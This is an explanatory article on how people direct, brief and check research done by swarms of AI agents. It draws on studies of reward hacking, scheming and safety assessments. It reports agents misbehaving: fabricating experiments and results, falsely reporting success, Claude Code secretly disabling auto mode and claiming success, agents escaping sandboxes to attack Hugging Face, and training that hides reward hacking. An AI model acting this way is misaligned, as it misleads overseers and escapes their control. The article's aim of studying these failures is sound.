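# How people direct and check research done by teams of autonomous AI agents

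## What a research swarm does and what is left for people to do

A research swarm is a group of AI agents that work on one research goal at the same time and share what they find. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a computer cluster for experiments, and chooses its own next action. A person writes down what the swarm should find out, starts it, and comes back hours, days or weeks later. The time from launch until the person receives the results is called a run. AI companies now do part of their own research this way, and academic groups have built swarms for biology and medicine.

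Suppose a researcher starts a swarm on a Friday to find out why a new training method makes a model worse at admitting ignorance. By Tuesday the swarm has run forty experiments and written a report with a proposed cause, some charts and a few suggestions for a follow-up. The researcher didn't watch the experiments and doesn't have time to read all the code behind them. Someone still has to decide how much of the report to believe and what to start next.

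Current evidence suggests that accepting a swarm's report without checking it would be a mistake. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished follow-ups to their own work, along with the conditions that a paper on each would have to meet. Nine frontier agents then wrote 15 papers each, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The benchmark tests individual agents, and a team whose members check one another may do better. But the papers looked like proper follow-ups, which makes such failures hard to notice when reading a report.

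### How agents work, alone and in a team

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. The model writes a request, such as to run a script or open a file. The harness carries it out and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. The loop ends when the model writes that the work is done or the budget runs out.

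A model's working memory is the text it can read at once, which has a maximum size. A run of several days can produce many times more text than fits, so agents write notes to files and the harness replaces older text with summaries. This loses details. On day three, an agent may have only a one-line note that something failed on day one, with no explanation of why. Agents run their code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that, if it works, keeps them from reaching anything outside it.

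The full record of the agents' work, including messages, code, tool calls and abandoned attempts, is called the trace. People read a separate report, which the agents write from whatever remains in their memory and notes.

Teams of agents can divide up work with or without a central controller. In *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026), a controller assigns the work, manages the parallel agents and checks each stage against a rubric, from drafting the task through planning, experiments and comparison runs to the written report. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) has no central planner. Its agents read a shared record of the experiments so far, form teams around promising hypotheses, criticise proposals before spending computing time on them, and share failures as well as successes.

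Agents share their work through a forum whose posts any agent can read, a code store that lets one agent start from another's working script, and direct messages for questions and requests. Sharing seems to help. With equal experimental budgets, the team that Gao and colleagues built reached a target in language-model training 1.9 times faster than Autoresearch, an earlier single-agent system. From an already strong starting point, the team found seven further improvements while the single agent found none. The equal budgets matter because a team could otherwise win just by running more experiments. The same channels also spread mistakes, and the whole team can end up building on one agent's wrong result.

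### The size of the runs and of the tasks

Team sizes range from nine agents in one Anthropic study to about 10,000, according to Live Science, in the OpenAI run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. That run took 88 hours, while a study of model architectures lasted ten weeks. The most useful cost figures cover a whole company rather than a single run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. By October the median had reached $2,400, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites a newer company report. These figures measure activity, so they include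 time agents spend making no progress.

How hard a task agents can manage is a separate matter. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. For most tasks METR hires skilled professionals, takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *k* for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

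p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

which gives one half when *t* equals *h*.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than a human on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was erratic on the rest.

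The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, an estimate that METR (2026) rechecked in January with a larger set of tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

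METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

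The gap between METR's tasks and work inside a laboratory is wider. METR built its standard set from self-contained tasks whose success a program can check, and the people who set the times start without context, as a new hire would. Researchers delegate messier tasks. From March to October, the share that OpenAI's agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight, though The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This compares self-contained tasks with messy ones, so it doesn't show that METR measured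 badly, but the laboratories' own numbers are probably a better guide for planning a run on real research.

METR's update also included work that somebody has to judge. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Destination-focused and direction-focused research

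*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a mid-2026 agenda for AI safety research, distinguishes destination-focused from direction-focused research. Destination-focused research aims at an end that someone can state in advance, such as making a program run twice as fast. Direction-focused research follows a promising line with no fixed end, for example when a result seems wrong and the researcher wants to know why, or when experience suggests a hypothesis and nobody can tell where it will lead. In practice, projects alternate between the two. A swarm explores many ideas, somebody picks one, the work on it aims at a definite end, and the answer suggests new directions.

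A person can often get by with looking only at the output when the research has a specific goal. If it has only a general direction, they also need to look at which approaches the agents took and why, which ones turned out to be dead ends, and which ones nobody tried. The agenda gives four reasons why this kind of open-ended work is harder to guide.

People can test whether a swarm has reached its goal, and sometimes how far it still has to go, but they have no ground truth or fixed signal to show that exploratory work has gone off course. The best approach may move the swarm further from its goal for a while, and a score that rewards every step forward will then lead agents to abandon that approach. Ha describes fully autonomous research agents as short-sighted hill-climbers with a narrow range of ideas, which would make this problem worse.

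Errors also compound, because later branches of exploration build on earlier ones, and a single uncaught mistake can invalidate all the work that depends on it. In a small example from mathematics, OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to The Rundown AI, a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A reader could point to that error, but a doubtful interpretation of an experiment is much harder to identify.

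Somebody then has to compare the lines of work and decide which to drop. The agenda goes too far in claiming that this kind of judgment doesn't exist when a swarm pursues a single goal, since rival methods for reaching that goal also compete. But a common score can rank those methods, whereas no such score can rank a half-explained anomaly against a half-built theory.

The last difficulty is tracing causes, which gets harder as the tree of experiments deepens because there are more earlier steps to check. A strange result in the thirtieth experiment may come from how a different agent cleaned the data in the fourth, for reasons that are no longer in that agent's working memory.

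These arguments draw on experience and have not yet been tested by experiment. The agenda reports that researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and fail to notice reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score or a reported success without doing what the person wanted. It also predicts that safety research will suffer more than work on making models more capable, because safety research depends more on exploration. Much of the agenda therefore calls for studies of which displays, summaries and intervention timings help people understand and direct agents.

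One commenter on *Human-Guided Agentic Research* thought that it focused too much on the failures of current models, and asked why anyone would need special tools if agents had research taste and reported faithfully. (Research taste is skill at choosing questions, methods and next steps where no test says which is best.) The commenter also noted that departing from the stated goal can be the whole point of research, if one finds something more important. The author conceded that the case for human guidance weakens if agents become as capable and as well aligned with human aims as people are, but doubted that anyone can tell when that has happened. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't quite address the point about departing from the goal, because a person who steers every agent back to the original question will also steer back the one that has found something better.

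The agenda differs in emphasis from scalable oversight, an older field that studies how people can supervise models more capable than themselves, often with the help of weaker models. The agenda focuses more on the problem that people who direct a swarm can't see what it is doing, though they might well recognise a bad decision if they saw it.

### What the person does, in order

OpenAI reports that its people still set the priorities and choose which ideas to follow up, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what coding agents write. For a single run, a person first chooses a task to hand over, and the choice depends a good deal on whether anything besides opinion can check the answer. Next the person writes the research brief, the instructions that set the question, limits, budget and form of report. The agents usually also need a score, a number that they and the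 person use to measure progress. Whoever sets the score has to expect the agents to try a great many times to raise it by any available means.

Once the run is under way, the person steers it, often at checkpoints, which are planned times to review the work and possibly change course. Over a recent six-month period, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

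When the results come back, the person has to reconstruct what the agents did, and the report alone isn't enough for that. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether the results reproduce. Until they know this, they can't check whether the findings are true and new.

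The person then judges whether the results matter, which takes taste and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. Finally, the person chooses what to launch next. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* admits that its author tends to accept one of the agent's suggested follow-ups instead of typing a new one. It suggests that putting the "do something different" box at the top of the list might help.

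### Three causes of a bad result

Incompetence means the agents try to do the task but make mistakes or poor choices. Reward hacking means they raise the score without achieving what the person wanted it to measure. Sabotage means a model spoils the work on purpose, for instance by wasting the budget, misreporting results or recommending poor next steps.

Incompetence, reward hacking and sabotage can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. If a report omits an obvious line of research, the agents may have run short of budget, failed to see its worth, or avoided it deliberately. Clearer instructions can help against incompetence and a better scoring method against reward hacking, but a person who suspects sabotage can no longer rely much on the agent's own explanation.

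Agents' incompetence often takes the form of ordinary mistakes. A commenter on the agenda who studies the inner workings of models has to send agents back to the project's documentation roughly a quarter of the time, because they revert to the field's standard techniques. The agents also rush to larger experiments and turn single findings into general rules. Having them report only the data, without interpretation, helped.

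The agenda's author ran into something closer to reward hacking while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study how an agent might subvert a setting called auto mode. Claude Code reported a success, and the author kept refining the attack. A few turns later, the author grew suspicious, searched the conversation and found that the agent had simply turned auto mode off.

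## Deciding which research to hand over

A search of the conversation exposed the auto mode trick. Few research results are so easy to check, so before giving a question to a swarm, a person should work out how the answer will be checked. This can matter more than how hard the task is. If a task has a good test, a failed attempt wastes some computing time, but without a test the agents may return a wrong answer that somebody then acts on.

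### Sorting a question by its check

A report usually makes several kinds of claim, so it helps to first list the claims that the finished report would contain and, for each one, the strongest check that the agents can't influence. A claim is gradable if that check compares it with an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and fuzzy if people have to judge it and may judge it wrongly.

The swarm that spent a weekend studying why a training method makes a model worse at admitting ignorance might report that the effect is real. Anyone can test that claim by running the model on fresh questions. The swarm might also name a cause, which people can partly check by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect goes away. If it adds that the finding should change how the company trains models, no test can settle whether that is right.

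The person then asks what would happen if the check missed an error. Fuzzy work can still go to agents if mistakes would do little harm and later work would expose them. If somebody will make an irreversible decision based on a fuzzy claim, a person should judge the claim, though agents can run the experiments behind it.

A check is also of little use unless somebody has time to do it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of coding agents a scope, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the swarms had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

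### The ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do research and ranks eight kinds of check. The ranking is based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true, and on how hard it is for an agent to pass with a false claim.

| Check | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof | A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, verifies every step of a theorem | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
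| 2. Executable test | A fitted equation predicts data that the agents never saw | Whether it is the true law or one of many equations that fit |
| 3. Physical measurement or simulation | A robotic laboratory makes a thin film and measures its conductivity | Whether the explanation holds outside the conditions tried |
| 4. Sources | A literature review ties each statement to a paper | Whether the paper supports the conclusion |
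| 5. Proxy score | An agent keeps a change because an internal metric rose | Whether the metric tracks what the person cares about |
| 6. Expert judgment | An astronomer assesses an agent's interpretation of a spectrum | Whether the expert is right |
| 7. Agreement between agents | Several agents debate a hypothesis and converge | Whether they share a mistake |
| 8. The model's own opinion | A model rates the novelty of its own idea | Almost everything |

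Even research that a machine can check needs a human reader. Writing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and checking it took 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, because Lean can't check that.

One project can contain claims from several rungs of the ladder. When an agent runs a telescope, follow-up observations show whether it chose a good target, but nothing similar tests its interpretation of a spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim often makes a weaker claim beside it seem better supported than it is. They also found that the developers of most systems release their code, but far fewer release the records needed to reproduce a run, so an outsider may have little to check.

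The order of the middle rungs is debatable. Ding and colleagues rank a proxy score above an expert because the score is more nearly automatic and agents can mislead a person. For swarms, though, the expert may well be the better check. A swarm can try hundreds of variations against a proxy score and is likely to find its flaws, but it can't do this with an expert who reads the result once. Ranking a model's opinion low is easier to defend. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers that researchers had designed to fool them.

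### Why safety research may be a special case

The expert's advantage shrinks if developers train agents on what experts approve of. This point is central to an argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

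Bowkis and colleagues start from the fuzzy tasks that such an assessment involves. Researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests. Somebody has to judge how much these reveal and combine many uncertain results into one probability. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise.

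This premise seems right, and it applies to more than the final assessment. Probing a model for weaknesses looks like a gradable task, but the agent doing it still decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

Bowkis and colleagues then argue that training on human approval leaves the errors that people miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch one time in ten, so they catch 50 of the 100. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, 55 remain, and reviewers catch about 10 of them. The number of missed errors falls slightly, from 50 to about 45, but the share that reviewers catch falls from half to less than a fifth.

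This kind of filtering makes errors harder to find without making the reviewed work worse. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Filtering alone would not cause this, but it could plausibly happen if training taught models to make their mistakes more persuasive, or if agents produced so much work that reviewers rushed.

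The evidence for this premise is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but the developers caught it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a more relevant experiment by Luo and colleagues. On a balanced set of cases, audits of AI-run research were right 53.7% of the time when the auditor had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing. With files from the work itself, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Finished papers can evidently hide failures, but an auditor who has those files can find many of them.

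Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. The invented experiments in Welleck's benchmark are another example, because people reviewing a colleague's paper don't usually ask whether the work took place.

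This premise has the least evidence behind it, though. Reviewers miss familiar errors too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers already published at leading AI venues. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes they examined. A reader that differs from the authors can evidently catch at least the objective mistakes that their peers overlooked. Once somebody has spotted a strange error, such as the revealing file name, it can be added to a checklist.

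The fourth premise is that errors are correlated. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers fail, and anyone who counted them as independent will be far too confident. Errors can also be correlated because agents share a model and training data, their human reviewers share biases, or a whole field shares a method.

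In a partial test reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all of them together caught 93. The systems therefore miss partly different errors, and a person can make those misses less correlated by not using one model for everything. However, Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and combining every system's complaints also combines their false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so adding more reviewers may not help much with a weakness they all share.

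The last premise is that feedback may come too late to correct a mistake in safety research. Science often recovers from poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and a better theory later led physicists to abandon the idea. An overoptimistic safety assessment, however, might lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

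This point is strong for the models that most worry Bowkis and colleagues, but current systems do provide some feedback. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got out of their sandboxes, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure did harm, but people learned about it and could respond. A model capable of permanently escaping human control might leave no such opportunity. The point therefore applies much more strongly to a final decision to deploy such a model than to an ordinary experiment on a current one.

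Together, the premises make a good case against letting agents write the final safety assessment, but a weaker one against handing over the experiments that go into it.

### What agents can take on earlier

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for handing over those experiments. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the physics, or can look at the professors' reputations and the peer review. People usually do some of both. They have good reason to think a trusted colleague is trying to do honest research. They have less such evidence about an AI agent, so they must rely more on checking the work.

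How well people can check research depends on its type. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, they mainly need to see whether a metric improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they also have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics limit what they can reasonably conclude. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue. These categories depend on which checks are available, not on how original the thinking is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

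Much alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is normal science in this sense. Researchers can run a model as often as they like, change its training and examine its internal workings, mostly without waiting for slow physical processes. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can judge this work about as well as they judge biology or physics, and that they will automate it earlier than conceptual alignment research.

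Conceptual work is harder because people have a poor record of settling disagreements by argument alone. Carlsmith proposes using large amounts of automated experimental research to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could put subtle flaws into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed the flaws to spot them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still grade, and use the result to estimate how well it will do on problems nobody can grade.

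That last step is the weak one, because an agent that has learned to give good answers and one that has learned to give answers graders like will look the same except on problems where the graders are wrong, and those are the problems that matter here. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to a task that nobody can evaluate. Carlsmith's experiments could still rule out bad methods, which would be very useful, but they can't show that a method that passed will keep working.

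Checking an idea is also different from checking that nothing is missing. A researcher can often test a possible confusion that an agent points out in an experiment, but may have nothing to test when the agent reports that the experiment looks sound. The omissions that every system in Litvak's study failed to catch are a simple version of this problem.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI capable of expert-level alignment research without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that a safety case for such an AI would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. His position is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly over how much an AI's success on work that people can grade should increase trust in its other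 work.

### Splitting a mixed project

Before handing over a task such as "find out whether this model is deceptive", a person has to decide what counts as deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a narrow definition, under which a model is deceptive if it says something under pressure that it privately knows to be false. Other definitions would lead to different experiments, and no test can determine which one captures what the person is worried about.

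Once the definition is fixed, agents can do much of the work. They can pressure a model in thousands of conversations and compare its answers with those it gives in a neutral setting. They can search for new situations that make it lie, and a person can replay any lie they find. They can also train a detector on the model's internal activity and score it on examples held out from training.

Agents can even look for remedies, as Chen and colleagues asked them to do for deception and nine other failures. The researchers chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument as one reason. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on small models. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks to find the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed on each. Its score was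 the geometric mean of those shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The method for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, but the choice of benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents had optimised on only one benchmark failed to generalise. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

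A person still has to decide what the results imply about the original question. Ten thousand honest answers don't show that a model won't deceive, although one lie that anyone can replay shows that it can. Someone must judge whether the tested situations resemble those in which deception would do harm, and whether the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Bowkis and colleagues give a related example, in which the important task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and an easier substitute is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at predicting those results without learning anything about lies that the tests miss.

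Splitting the project this way makes it manageable, but it can hide flaws in the definitions. A researcher who runs the experiments personally may notice an answer that is technically true but misleading, and realise that the definition of deception was too narrow. If the agents return only a rate of false statements, nobody sees that answer. Researchers can catch some of these cases by reading a sample of conversations before looking at the scores, though a sample can easily miss a rare one.

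Trying to fix a model's deception can also make it harder to detect. Carlsmith cites work by Baker and colleagues in which training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. If agents train a model until it passes the deception tests, a pass is much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive. It is safer to find out whether the model is deceptive before anyone tries to fix it, and to keep some tests out of training altogether.

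Combining the parts is harder still. Suppose the agents run ten sound experiments and, in all ten, take the model's answers in a neutral setting to be what it really believes. A model that tells the same lie with and without pressure would pass all ten. A person who counted the passes as independent pieces of evidence would then be wrong about the model, even though each experiment measured what it was designed to measure.

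## Writing the research brief

The agents in that last example needed some way to establish what the model really believes. Their instructions didn't give one, so they picked the obvious candidate and treated a neutral answer as its real belief. A person can settle such things in the research brief before the run starts. The agents will settle whatever the brief leaves open, often without mentioning it.

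### What goes into a brief

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reproduce the briefing they gave their agents in the study of ten alignment failures. For hallucination, they first define the failure in terms of behaviour: a model that answers from a document must assert only what the document supports, and must still be useful. They explain the score and warn that refusing or hedging won't raise it. They list the benchmarks, with the model's current result on each and a hint about how to improve that result. They also tell the agents that a hidden benchmark will retest the method. They then set hard rules, such as no training on benchmark data and a limit on computing time.

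That is nearly enough when a score defines success. For a more open question, the writer should also explain the purpose, because an agent that knows which decision depends on the answer can better choose between a rough estimate and a slow, exact one. The brief has to define what counts as an answer, including a negative one, or the agents have a reason to keep going until something looks positive. It also needs to include the models, data and definitions that agents may not change, a budget, some starting directions, and when agents should stop or ask.

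The last part of the brief sets the form of the report, which should include failures. A cause that the agents tested and ruled out can be as useful as the one they propose. Before any training, Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method and why it expected the method to work. The system locked that text and reused it when the result came in, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.

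The report should also list anything in the brief that the agents didn't do. The agents in Welleck's benchmark had detailed specifications, no time limit and up to five retries. Welleck found that they still replaced required experiments with fewer or easier ones without permission, and treated limited checks of their own work as evidence that they had finished. A more detailed brief probably wouldn't have prevented this, but an item-by-item account of the work makes these problems easier to notice.

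People tend to add a different kind of detail when they write for AI. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals who use AI heavily to describe the same months-long project once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The descriptions averaged 175 words for colleagues and 346 for AI. Both covered motivation, goals, deliverables, check-ins, dream outcomes and open questions. Participants gave colleagues a general aim with room to explore, like a compass, but laid out the route for the AI system, like railway tracks. When writing for AI, all 16 specified the outputs in detail, eight listed the sources to use, and seven set conditions under which the system had to stop and report.

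Nobody tested these descriptions by running them, so the study shows what experienced users believe AI systems need, which may not be what helps. The best evidence on what helps comes from a team of agents at Anthropic that had almost no prescribed path to follow.

### Nine agents and a loose brief

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The weak teacher represents people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

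In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent had its own sandbox, tools for training models, and working code for earlier methods. The agents could share findings and code with each other. They didn't have the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

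PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

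Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could start from those methods, invent others, and request scores as often as they liked. The agents also cheated in several ways, and their methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Even so, the result is a very large gain on an open problem.

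Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes the starting points as intentionally ambiguous. One agent received a suggestion to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another received a suggestion to consider weighting some training examples more than others. Beyond that, the agents chose their own ideas and experiments.

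### Keeping the agents from all doing the same thing

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without starting directions. The agents quickly settled on similar ideas. The team improved more slowly than with directions and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human score.

To measure this loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were pursuing at each moment. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*, the entropy in bits is

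H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Nine agents in nine families give an entropy of 3.17 bits. With six agents in one family and three in another, entropy is 0.92 bits, and with all nine in one family it is zero. The directed team kept its variety, but the undirected team's entropy fell quickly as agents crowded into a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own answers.

That experiment had only one team in each condition, so luck may explain part of the difference, and later work by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on it. They found that researchers' ideas didn't help, and they also tested variety directly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Seven teams of five agents received no human idea, seven teams shared one idea, and in seven teams each agent had a different one. Different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9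 bits against 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits. The unguided teams finished with the highest scores, but their lead was within the margin of error.

These results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a complete written method and told them to implement it faithfully before changing it, whereas Anthropic's nine agents had only a vague suggestion. Chen's teams also shared a survey of the literature and used a newer model. Nobody has tested the effects of these differences separately. Giving each agent a different vague direction takes only a sentence per agent, so it's probably still worth doing, but it isn't a reliable way to keep a team diverse for days.

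Isolating the agents doesn't solve the problem either, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Gao and colleagues cut off communication among six agents, five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments. The six agents together spent about a third of their budget on duplicated work.

When agents try several methods and settle on the one that works best, they converge for a good reason. It's more worrying when they converge before they have any evidence, as they did in *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents train existing language models further. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool. At hour 36, one agent noted that every model the team had trained depended on that one dataset.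 The team then tried alternatives and dropped them because they scored lower, but the alternatives were competing with a recipe that already had a day and a half of work behind it.

A writer who wants more variety can reserve part of the budget for it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests, based on only a single run, that one attempt in every so many should use an untried mechanism, however likely the agent thinks it is to work. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that let agents train a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. On two alignment failures, filtered runs scored as well as or better than ordinary ones. In open-ended safety audits, one of the winning methods did much better than its counterpart from the ordinary runs, and the other did worse.

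Another option is to clear the agents' memory. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) periodically copies an agent's files into several branches, starts each with an empty conversation, and continues from the branch that scores highest. With equal computing, this beat uninterrupted runs across 13 tasks. An agent's history evidently helps keep it stuck on the same approach. But choosing a branch this way requires a reliable score, which direction-focused research often lacks.

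### Workflows and ready-made ideas

Wen and colleagues also compared free agents with agents on a fixed workflow, and vague directions with specific ideas written in advance. They saw consistent results across many runs in their development logs but didn't confirm them at full scale, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from comparing directed and undirected teams.

Agents given a fixed workflow had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a small test, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. They did worse than agents given no workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went on to planning and full training, while agents without one first ran a quick experiment to check the assumption.

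Claude generated a large pool of specific proposals before the run. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents with vague directions. The proposals clustered around a few approaches, again including self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents without a list could change course after an early bad result instead of using more compute on the next proposal. Judging by the logs, copying every finding into each agent's own workspace also works better than giving agents a search tool, because copying lets them come across results they wouldn't have known to look for.

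The harm came from prescribed steps and ideas, so none of this is evidence against strict definitions or limits. The task also had a score that exposed a poor choice within hours. In research that is harder to score, a poor choice may go unnoticed, and a fixed step such as "reproduce the effect before explaining it" may be worth some lost flexibility. Still, a writer should generally be strict about what the agents must find out and give them latitude in how they do it.

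### How unstated requirements become the agents' decisions

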